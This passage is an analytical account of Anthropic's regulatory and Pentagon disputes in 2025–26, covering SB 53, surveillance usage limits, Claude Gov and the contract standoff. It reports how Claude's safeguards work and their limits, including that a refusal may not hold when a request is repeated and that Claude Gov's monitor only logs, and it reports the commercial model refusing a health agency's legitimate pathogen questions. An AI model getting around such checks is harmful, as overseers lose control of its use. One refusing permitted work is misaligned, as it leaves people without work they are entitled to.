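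### Who pays for the rules

The charge of regulatory capture fits SB 53 poorly. Anthropic must carry out all of the law's duties, while a startup below the revenue threshold is exempt from the heavier ones. The law also does not create anything like the Civil Aeronautics Board, since no official can stop a company from releasing a model.

Sacks was also wrong to hold Anthropic principally responsible for the wave of state AI bills. More than 1,000 were pending before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and most were on other subjects. His claim is stronger if he means only laws on frontier models, because Anthropic was the only major lab that backed California's. But Wiener had got a stricter bill through the legislature the year before.

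In August 2026 Amodei went further and wrote on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. But SB 53 could not have slowed the leading labs much, because by Anthropic's own account it mostly required what they already did.

That October, the press obtained a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices, which gave Sacks a better target. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier model. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If computing power keeps getting cheaper and the threshold stays the same, more companies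 will cross it every year.

Anthropic can reply that its June framework exempted companies with low revenue and modest research budgets. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, described the draft as a translation of that framework into legislative language. With such an exemption, a small company could cross the computing threshold and still have no duties. But a startup would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, noted that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would take on the same duties as Anthropic, which has 130 times as much revenue.

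Startups could also suffer indirectly. Most build products on models that others have trained, so they would have to wait if a regulator held up a release. In August Sacks said that a "DMV for AI", named after the state offices that license American drivers, would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the country against China. Kahn replied that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than a frontier lab does under federal law, a quip he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and that the city still has over 3,000 restaurants. He admitted that big chains probably comply more easily. His comparison weakens the idea that regulation must destroy competition, but it answers the worry about queues less well, because a restaurant can change its menu without waiting for an inspector.

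### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic's support for chip export controls is harder to explain as an attack on American startups. In January 2026 Amodei said that letting advanced Nvidia chips go to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Export controls mainly hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers. Anthropic also gives up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei's statement calls the sum significant but gives no figure. However, Chinese labs compete with Anthropic, and the controls hold them back. Anthropic's position could therefore reflect concern about national security, market share, or both.

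Anthropic's commercial interest is plainest in open-source AI, because a startup that can use a free model may not need to pay for Claude. Chinese developers publish some of their models for anyone to download, modify and run, and Sacks said that two American startups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, had built on one of them, Kimi K2.5. In July 2026 he argued that labelling such models as tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", as *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reported. Sacks considers the allegations of theft unproven, but if they are true, a company could object to the theft without seeking regulatory capture. Amodei wrote in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific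 risks, a position that doesn't specify how much room.

Anthropic also suffered politically. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that Amodei was in Washington in December 2025 trying to repair relations with the White House. The following June, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had had a far rougher time in Trump's Washington than OpenAI. A company that hopes to control its regulator would normally avoid a feud with the government that appoints the regulator. This counts against the idea of a "sophisticated" strategy, although a company can pursue its interests clumsily.

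A reputation for safety may be commercially valuable. Cautious customers may prefer a supplier that worries about its product's risks, and a founder who warns that the technology is frighteningly powerful is also advertising its power to investors. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously during these disputes, but Bloomberg attributed this partly to demand for its coding tools, so the growth is poor evidence that a reputation for safety increases sales. Besides, a company can earn such a reputation without regulation. SB 53 probably reduces the advantage, because it makes Anthropic's large competitors publish safety frameworks too.

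### Whether Anthropic believes its warnings

After the October exchange, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one reporter's impression, but the history supports it, since the two men published their account of the boat in 2016, years before Anthropic existed and had products to sell.

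Anthropic's conduct is more open to criticism. Albergotti cited Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that the company's employees are genuinely worried but finds its mission hypocritical. Shapira thinks Anthropic makes building AI seem acceptable for everyone by doing it anyway. Thompson pressed Clark on a similar point, asking why private companies should make AI if it is like nuclear weapons, which American law does not let them make. Clark answered that AI is more like a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. His answer supports regulating AI companies but does not explain why Anthropic should be one of them.

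Sacks made a similar challenge to the labs in September 2026, which Constantin (2026) summarized in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* as a call to slow down without asking for anything in return. CBS News reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that he thought concern about AI was "becoming a panic".

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks to give engineers time to build better safeguards. Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). A company that privately thought the dangers were imaginary would have little reason to delay its most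 important product, although six weeks is not long, and OpenAI announced a similar step within hours, which reduces the competitive disadvantage for both. In the same essay Amodei continued to call for regulation, including mandatory risk assessments whenever a lab starts developing a new model and government power to block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

### Who would control an AI regulator

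Sacks's argument was stronger by late 2026 than when he first made it, because Anthropic was asking for more. In 2025 it supported disclosure. Since June 2026 it has also wanted outside evaluators and some way to block dangerous models. Companies would have more to gain from capturing the bodies that hold these powers, and those bodies will need experts on frontier models, many of whom work for the large labs or used to. People also move from government to the labs. In March 2026 Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had hired officials behind the Biden administration's AI policy, according to the partisan site MRC Free Speech America (2026). The investor Marc Andreessen has said that under this policy AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist". That is a critic's account of what officials intended, and Amodei had already answered that Anthropic hires from both parties.

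Even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, people who believe that only careful companies should build powerful AI might design a system in which very few companies can. In August, Sacks described the disagreement as one between Amodei, who thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, and himself and his allies, who think it is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replied to his critics that AI does tend to concentrate economic power, because it needs so much computing power, but that this is very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts that, according to people he trusted, Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Baker's secondhand account is weak evidence.

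Sacks did not persuade the whole administration that lighter rules were better. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, he still favoured little or no regulation after leaving the czar's post, but Hegseth, who had blacklisted Anthropic, was pushing for stricter controls on advanced models such as Mythos.

The best reply to Sacks is that the risk of capture is a reason to design a regulator carefully, and that without one the labs supervise themselves. Some people who want AI regulated share his suspicion of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, criticized the leaked bill as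 too easy on large labs. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model, and would probably depend on an evaluator chosen by the lab to know what was happening inside the lab. Mowshowitz thought this looked like "choosing to prioritize their business interests". Cimino defended the court's role as a guard against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use the power.

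Mowshowitz's complaint is closer to the airline example than Sacks's is, since it is about a large company helping to arrange its own supervision. Both complaints can be true, because a bill can be lenient with the biggest labs and still cost a growing competitor more than it can easily afford. In his November essay, Amodei proposed giving independent auditors "employee-like access" to the labs, which would help with the problem Mowshowitz describes if someone other than the lab chose the auditors.

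## Anthropic's usage limits and the surveillance question

Anthropic supported laws that would bind every large developer, and it also sets rules for its own customers. Those rules had already annoyed the White House by September 2025, a month before Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture. They restrict surveillance by government customers more than American law does.

### Three layers of restriction

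Training, the first of Claude's three layers of protection, cannot guarantee a refusal. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its San Francisco lawsuit, explains that a model generates answers by sampling from a range of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Claude might therefore refuse a request once and comply when it is repeated.

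The second layer, the real-time safeguards, can lead to penalties as well as blocked answers. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn a customer it suspects of breaking the rules, or limit or end the customer's access. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described several cases in which governments had used Claude to surveil people. Anthropic evidently catches at least some of the customers who break its rules.

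The third layer is the usage policy itself, which had a broad ban on surveillance as of late November 2026. Customers may not track people without consent by monitoring their location, communications, online activities or associations. The ban extends to "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies even when someone else gathered the records. Customers also may not use Claude for predictive policing or to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. Police can still use Claude for legal research, and anyone can use it to analyze anonymized data, as long as the work does not serve a forbidden purpose.

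The policy lets Anthropic write different terms for a government customer if it judges that the contract and the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic did this for national security agencies and also gave them a different model.

### How Claude Gov differs

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025 (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025), about three months after the Pentagon began using it. All three layers are looser in Claude Gov than in the commercial version.

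According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the company trained the models to "refuse less" when they work with classified information, and they are better at reading defense documents and at languages important to intelligence agencies. Anthropic put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

The safeguards on Claude Gov only keep a record. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything or change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts.

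Anthropic's role largely ends once it delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then run their own security tests and evaluate the model with prompts that imitate real work, comparing its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic answers questions but does not supervise. The model does not change after the Pentagon approves and installs it. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and must train a replacement, which goes through the same tests. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) covered an April court filing in which the company argued that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model.

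Much of this account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, who has an obvious interest in it. But the government offered no evidence against it, and its lawyers backed away from their earlier claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. Anthropic can still influence Claude Gov through training before delivery. The D.C. Circuit case raised the question of whether such training could legally count as manipulation.

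The two limits on military use therefore worked as a promise. If a Pentagon analyst had used Claude Gov to profile Americans in bulk, the model might have refused, but Anthropic would not have been alerted and would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a news report. It is hard to call this a "veto" over military operations, as Hegseth did. The promise still had some value, because government lawyers and contractors have to take contract terms seriously, and Anthropic could presumably have stopped supplying new models if it had discovered a breach.

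### Police contractors and the CDC

Anthropic's rules caused friction with civilian agencies before the Pentagon dispute became public. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the company had refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement for an exception covering some tasks, including surveillance of American citizens. The ban on such surveillance restricted how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use Claude, because all three conduct surveillance.

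Albergotti's sources, two unnamed senior officials, suspected that Anthropic was enforcing its policy selectively for political reasons and keeping the wording vague so that it could interpret the rules as it liked. One objected that Anthropic was passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. The officials also said that some contractors had no alternative, since in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. Anthropic declined to comment.

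Little evidence supports the suspicion of political enforcement. Albergotti gave no example of Anthropic treating one customer better than another, and he wrote that the rule had long been in effect. The complaint about vagueness is fairer. The policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context, and Anthropic has admitted that an earlier version was hard to follow. That version's exceptions for back-office tools and analytical applications sometimes left customers unsure what they could do. Anthropic said in its *Usage policy update* that the new wording was clearer but did not change what the policy allowed.

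OpenAI's policy banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring is acceptable if the law authorizes it. Anthropic's policy had no such exception. The Pentagon later sought much the same exception when it demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use".

Albergotti compared Claude with Microsoft Office. An agency that buys Office can use Excel to count weapons or pencils without telling Microsoft which. The comparison describes well what government buyers expect, and an agency that pays for a model and then discovers it cannot use it has a real grievance. But Claude, unlike a spreadsheet, can do part of an investigator's work, such as reading a suspect's messages and deciding which ones matter, so Anthropic has more reason than Microsoft to care how its product is used.

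The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), by contrast, happened because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. A disease agency has ordinary reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, but the same questions may look suspicious coming from a member of the public. An email from Anthropic's side of the Pentagon talks described the problem as "almost resolved", so the repair took some time.

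The CDC episode helps the government's case in one respect, because it shows that a customer may not learn what a model will refuse until it refuses legitimate work. A refusal during a military operation would be far more serious than one at a health agency. However, the CDC had the wrong version of the product for its needs, whereas the police contractors had run into a rule that Anthropic meant to keep.

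### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government often needs a warrant from a judge to get private records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of where a customer's phone has been. But agencies can buy similar records without one.

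Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, described this market in a brief supporting Anthropic, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Commercial brokers collect the data that phones, apps and websites produce about their users, combine it with public records and credit bureau information, and sell the resulting profiles. The groups argued that no federal statute stops an agency from buying data it would otherwise need a court order to obtain, and that intelligence agencies read *Carpenter* and similar decisions narrowly.

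The ACLU and CDT are advocates, but several of their examples come from the government's own documents:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which its staff could search with internal approval alone.
- Five parts of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA), bought access to "netflow" records, which can reveal what people look at online. One of the five was the security agency that vetted Anthropic for its Top Secret clearance.
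- The FBI and two other agencies bought access to a tool that monitors social media posts, maps a person's contacts and estimates their emotions.

The military also bought data from X-Mode, which paid developers to include its tracking code in their apps, among them a weather app, a Muslim prayer app and dating apps. Special Operations Command bought Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere.

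In 2022 a panel advising the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also warned that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives". It observed that the government could never have ordered billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had much the same effect. The office issued a policy framework for commercial data in 2024, but the framework is the agencies' own policy and lacks the force of a statute.

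### How a model builds a profile

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that each of these records may be harmless alone, but that powerful AI can assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". An invented example shows how this might work.

Suppose an agency buys a month of location data, without names, from phones in one city. One phone spends most nights at the same house and most weekdays at a hospital. Property records give the name of the house's owner, and a public staff page lists a nurse with that name. The agency can now be fairly confident whose phone it is.

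The phone is also at a church on Sunday mornings and at a union hall two evenings a month. Purchase records from a second broker include prenatal vitamins. A public social media account under the nurse's first name has complaints about staffing at the hospital and photographs from a protest where the phone was also present. A model could use these records to write a one-page profile with the nurse's name, job, religion, politics and closest friends, and a guess that she is pregnant. The agency has not broken into anything or sought a court order, and the nurse has not told anyone in the government any of this.

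A human analyst could do the same work, but for far fewer people. If an analyst needs two working days for each person, profiling a million people would take 8,000 analysts a full year. No agency would spend that much effort on people it had no reason to suspect, so the labor required protected most people even where the law did not. A language model removes much of that labor. It can also read location records, web histories and social media posts together despite their different formats, which the ACLU and CDT consider one of the main changes AI brings.

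The model can also be wrong. If the phone belongs to the nurse's sister, who lives in the same house, the agency has mixed up two women's lives. An error rate of 1% across a million profiles would give 10,000 people false profiles. Anthropic warned in its complaint that AI surveillance is more likely to make mistakes than older methods and makes each mistake matter more. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

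Better technology affects these two arguments against surveillance differently. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about the nurse but reveal more about her. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons depends largely on current models being unreliable, so it might weaken as they improve, while the main objection to surveillance would get stronger.

Parts of this already happen, according to the ACLU and CDT, whose brief says US Customs and Border Protection uses a program to analyze drivers' travel patterns and flag "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. The brief does not show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude to profile Americans in bulk. The Pentagon dismissed Anthropic's two limits as red herrings, Axios reported. If the Pentagon had no such plans, it would have given up little by accepting the surveillance limit, though it could argue that Anthropic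 would then have given up little by dropping it.

### Who draws the line

The administration's main objection was about who had authority over the military. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". In a March 2026 court filing, the Justice Department called those terms "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban*, 2026). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in an April post that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

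There is a serious democratic argument against letting suppliers add their own restrictions on surveillance. Americans elect the Congress that writes surveillance law, and courts can strike down a law that violates the Constitution, but nobody elected Amodei. If suppliers could add restrictions, an agency's powers would depend on which company it bought from, and the next company might refuse to support border enforcement or a war it disliked. Congress has also known about agencies buying data and had years to stop it, and Amodei wrote that members of both parties oppose the practice. On this view, Congress's failure to act is itself a decision, and Anthropic was trying to get by contract what opponents of these purchases had not won in Congress.

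Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He made the narrower claim that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, and that Anthropic did not want to provide the tool for it in the meantime. A legislature that allowed agencies to buy a list of phone locations did not necessarily mean to let them automatically profile everyone on it.

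The officials also do not address who decides when no law covers a practice. Staff at the Defense Intelligence Agency needed only their own agency's permission to search its American location data. An "any lawful use" clause would leave such choices to the executive branch, with no judge involved and often no statute to apply. Courts have trouble correcting this because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their data. In practice, a supplier's usage limits were often the only restriction beyond the agency's own rules. Those limits are a poor substitute for a law, since Anthropic could change them at any time and could not check whether the Pentagon followed them.

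The officials have a stronger argument when they say the limit would be hard to apply. It banned "mass surveillance of Americans" but allowed analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. The NSA collects huge amounts of communications abroad, and these include Americans' messages because their data often travels through other countries. An analyst who asks Claude to search such a collection for a foreign spy's contacts may turn up thousands of Americans. Anthropic supports lawful counterintelligence, so it would presumably allow the search. It is less clear whether it would let the analyst profile all those Americans, or only the twenty who wrote to the spy most often. The commercial policy is stricter, banning the tracking of even one person without consent, but it would make Claude nearly useless to an intelligence agency.

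Congress could settle most of this dispute by requiring a warrant before an agency buys or analyzes Americans' data in bulk. "Any lawful use" would then exclude much of what Anthropic feared, and the Pentagon could accept the restriction without having a supplier impose it.

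## The Pentagon contract talks, December 2025 to February 2026

Emil Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and started by reading the contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic's contract had "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". He said it ruled out using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He thought such a contract would suit an insurance company, and he blamed the Biden officials who had signed the first one.

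Some of that blame belongs to the Trump administration, whose Pentagon awarded Anthropic the $200 million agreement in July 2025, when both limits were already in the terms. Michael may also have overstated what the terms prohibited, since Amodei later listed operational planning among the jobs Claude was doing for the military. Still, 25 pages is a lot for a user to keep in mind, and Michael sought simpler terms from every AI supplier.

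Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) dates the demand for "all lawful uses" to September, when the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, the platform that offers commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff. Anthropic gave way on everything except the two limits.

### The missile question

Michael tested Anthropic's usage limits with scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night while the troops sleep, and an AI-guided laser could shoot them down when no human could. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception for that. In another, missiles are approaching at hypersonic speed and the military has 90 seconds to act. According to Michael, Anthropic's people said that "maybe" this was an exception too, but that he should call them every time he needed one.

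An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and said every version of the contract language the company proposed would have allowed missile defense (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

Officials' accounts of the remark differ slightly. In a court declaration, Michael placed it at a meeting on 4 December 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a defense official who placed it in January, described the weapon as a nuclear missile, and paraphrased Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his account, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage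 policy.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone from Anthropic may have said "call us" about cases nobody had foreseen, while the company's drafts covered missile defense all along. If so, the drafts matter more because, unlike a remark in a meeting, they would have bound the company.

Michael's wider complaint to Anthropic, which doesn't depend on who said what, was that he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department". A contract can make exceptions for drone swarms and missiles, but an enemy may try something that isn't on the list. Then either Amodei has to decide by telephone whether the limit applies, or a Pentagon lawyer has to interpret Anthropic's wording in a hurry.

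### Emails, a memo and an essay

Amodei and Michael began emailing on 4 December, the day of the disputed meeting, and traded draft contract language for three months. Michael remembers "knockdown, drag-out negotiations", but the court, which had the emails, found them consistently respectful. On 15 January Amodei explained his proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. In one of his emails, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

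Hegseth had already left Michael little room to compromise. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief until 8 July to put the "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

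The memorandum listed seven priority projects. One would develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", a kill chain being the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If he meant alignment in the sense AI companies use, he was rejecting an argument that Amodei set out in full six days later.

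On 12 January, in a speech about GenAI.mil, Hegseth said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) describes this as a veiled reference to Anthropic. GenAI.mil included Google, OpenAI and xAI but not Anthropic.

Amodei also published a long essay that month. He warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and argued that democracies need hard limits on their own use of AI, including in surveillance and autonomous weapons. The essay was about the dangers of AI in general, not the contract, but the Pentagon evidently read it as part of the dispute. It takes up 88 pages of the record that the government later filed to justify its penalties, compared with four pages for Michael's memorandum explaining the risk.

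News of the talks reached the press in January. Michael believes Anthropic leaked it to recruit researchers from OpenAI and win customers who dislike Trump. He found it suspicious that, of everything the two sides had discussed, the stories concentrated on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but those were the two restrictions still in dispute. Administration officials were also talking to reporters anonymously. In February one of them told Axios that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic paid "a price for forcing our hand like this", a remark Scientific American repeated.

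### The Maduro raid

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela on 3 January. They had access to Claude through Palantir, a defense contractor that includes the model in some of its data analysis software. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* could not establish exactly what Claude did. Albergotti thought it did nothing important. People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a custom Palantir application, often just to make it easier to use.

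The dispute is over a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir after the raid. Albergotti reported that the raid came up at a regular check-in, and that a senior Palantir executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved. He reported that the executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon.

Officials described this conversation in stronger terms over time. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), published on 13 February, an official complained that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid. Two days later, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official said the question implied disapproval, because "people were shot". By March Michael was telling Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been "trying to get classified information" and had implied that it might pull its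 software or add a guardrail to stop an operation.

Anthropic said it had not discussed any specific operation with the Pentagon and had talked to its partners only about routine technical matters. Amodei repeated the denial to Hegseth in person.

The government's evidence is thin. It rests on a secondhand account of a Palantir executive's impression of a conversation. Michael did not name the Anthropic executive in his court declaration, and the record does not show whether the person was worried about the raid's morality, its legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael cited no attempt by Anthropic to stop anything. In his own memorandum, he described the use as "clearly permitted" by the existing contract, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any penalty, that Anthropic did not object to it.

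Michael drew a more reasonable conclusion about dependence. Claude was the only model on classified systems at the time, and he recalled thinking, "what if this software went down", or refused an order in the next fight and left troops at risk. Taking this to Hegseth was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", he said in a podcast quoted in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). Any military should worry about relying on one supplier for something it uses in combat, because even a friendly supplier could go bankrupt or suffer an outage. The usual remedy is a second supplier. Michael said "I need redundancy", so he looked for several and wanted to give them all the same terms.

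### The meeting of 24 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington on Tuesday, 24 February. Hegseth brought his deputy, Steve Feinberg, and Michael, as well as the Pentagon's acquisition chief, chief spokesman and top lawyer. Before the meeting, a defense official told Axios that the talks were still going on because "we need them and we need them now" (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026).

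One official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source said it was cordial and that nobody raised their voice. Heck later described the conversation in a court declaration, and the government did not dispute her description. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that he would love to work with Anthropic. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

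Hegseth also brought up Palantir and the Maduro raid. Amodei replied that the two limits had never hindered anyone's work in the field and repeated that Claude could be used to automate missile defense.

Hegseth ended with an ultimatum that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by about 5 p.m. on Friday. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of work with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

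Hegseth chose the deadline himself, although his January memorandum gave the department until July to change its contracts. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, told Axios that three days was far too short for a question about mass surveillance and lethal force, and that the administration had signed a contract and was "trying to break it" (*Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight*, 2026).

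### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets a president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders if national defense requires it. According to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, the act also allows loans and other incentives to raise production, and voluntary agreements with industry. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get more vaccines and ventilators. A ventilator manufacturer can fill such an order by making more ventilators or by changing which customer it supplies first.

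A senior defense official told Axios that Hegseth wanted to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. A defense consultant suggested that Anthropic could argue in court that the act can speed up production of commercially available goods, but that the company would be supplying custom software already tailored to sensitive government work.

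Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, found the statute ambiguous and thought its reach depended on what the government was demanding. The Pentagon could, for instance, have demanded Claude Gov without the two contract terms, which would be fairly close to an ordinary order for an existing product. Or it could have demanded that Anthropic retrain the model until it stopped refusing requests, which would force engineers to build something their company does not sell to anyone.

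Albergotti expected the Pentagon to use the act and thought this might suit both sides, since the military would get Claude without restrictions and Anthropic could say it had no choice. Others were alarmed, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, who said Congress had not passed the law to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by Friday.

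Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. The San Francisco court later used the same point against the government.

The Pentagon has a partial answer, because a supplier can be both indispensable and dangerous. A country that buys all its gas from a hostile neighbor, for example, needs that neighbor and is right to fear it. Michael's worry after the raid was roughly of this kind. But the two remedies still conflict. The supply-chain label is meant for saboteurs, and if Hegseth thought Anthropic was one, he should not have wanted to force its engineers to build a special model for classified networks. If he thought compulsion would solve the problem, then the problem was Anthropic's terms rather than its loyalty.

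One official told Albergotti that Hegseth would carry out both threats at once, which is even harder to defend. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since either one, carried out, would hurt Anthropic badly, and Hegseth only needed the company to believe one of them.

### Amodei's refusal

On Wednesday or Thursday the Pentagon made what it called its "best and final offer". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said the new text was "framed as compromise" but came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, posted on Thursday that the department would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

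Amodei published his refusal that day, 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, but would keep its models available while the Pentagon moved to another supplier. He also repeated that Anthropic had cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and this time he put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars.

Michael replied on X that Amodei was "a liar" with "a God-complex" who wanted to control the military personally. According to Defense One (2026), he also said again that troops should not have to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a drone swarm, although by his own account Anthropic had granted an exception for that case.

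### Whether Claude is reliable enough

Amodei says that today's leading AI models "are simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and says it did not accept. He does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He calls partly autonomous ones, like those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and thinks even fully autonomous ones may prove critical.

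Anthropic's terms required only that a person stay involved in the decision to fire, which left the military many ways to use Claude. In March, during the war with Iran, the military was still using it, and Ma reported that AI was helping troops rapidly identify potential targets.

Amodei's statement gives no test results, so readers have to take his word on how often Claude would make mistakes, but there are general reasons to believe him. Claude can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, which is a bad quality in a weapon. The Inquirer also mentions a simulated nuclear war at King's College London in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all quickly favored launching warheads. The simulation didn't test whether a drone would pick the right target, but it raises doubts about the models' judgment.

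Michael told the press that the military was working out how much autonomy to allow according to the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He did not argue that Claude was ready. In a sentence quoted in The Republic, he said he wanted a "reliable, steady partner" to work with him on autonomy, and spoke of "someday". His position was fairly close to Amodei's offer of joint research. Both men thought the United States might need autonomous weapons, and disagreed mainly about who should decide when the technology was good enough.

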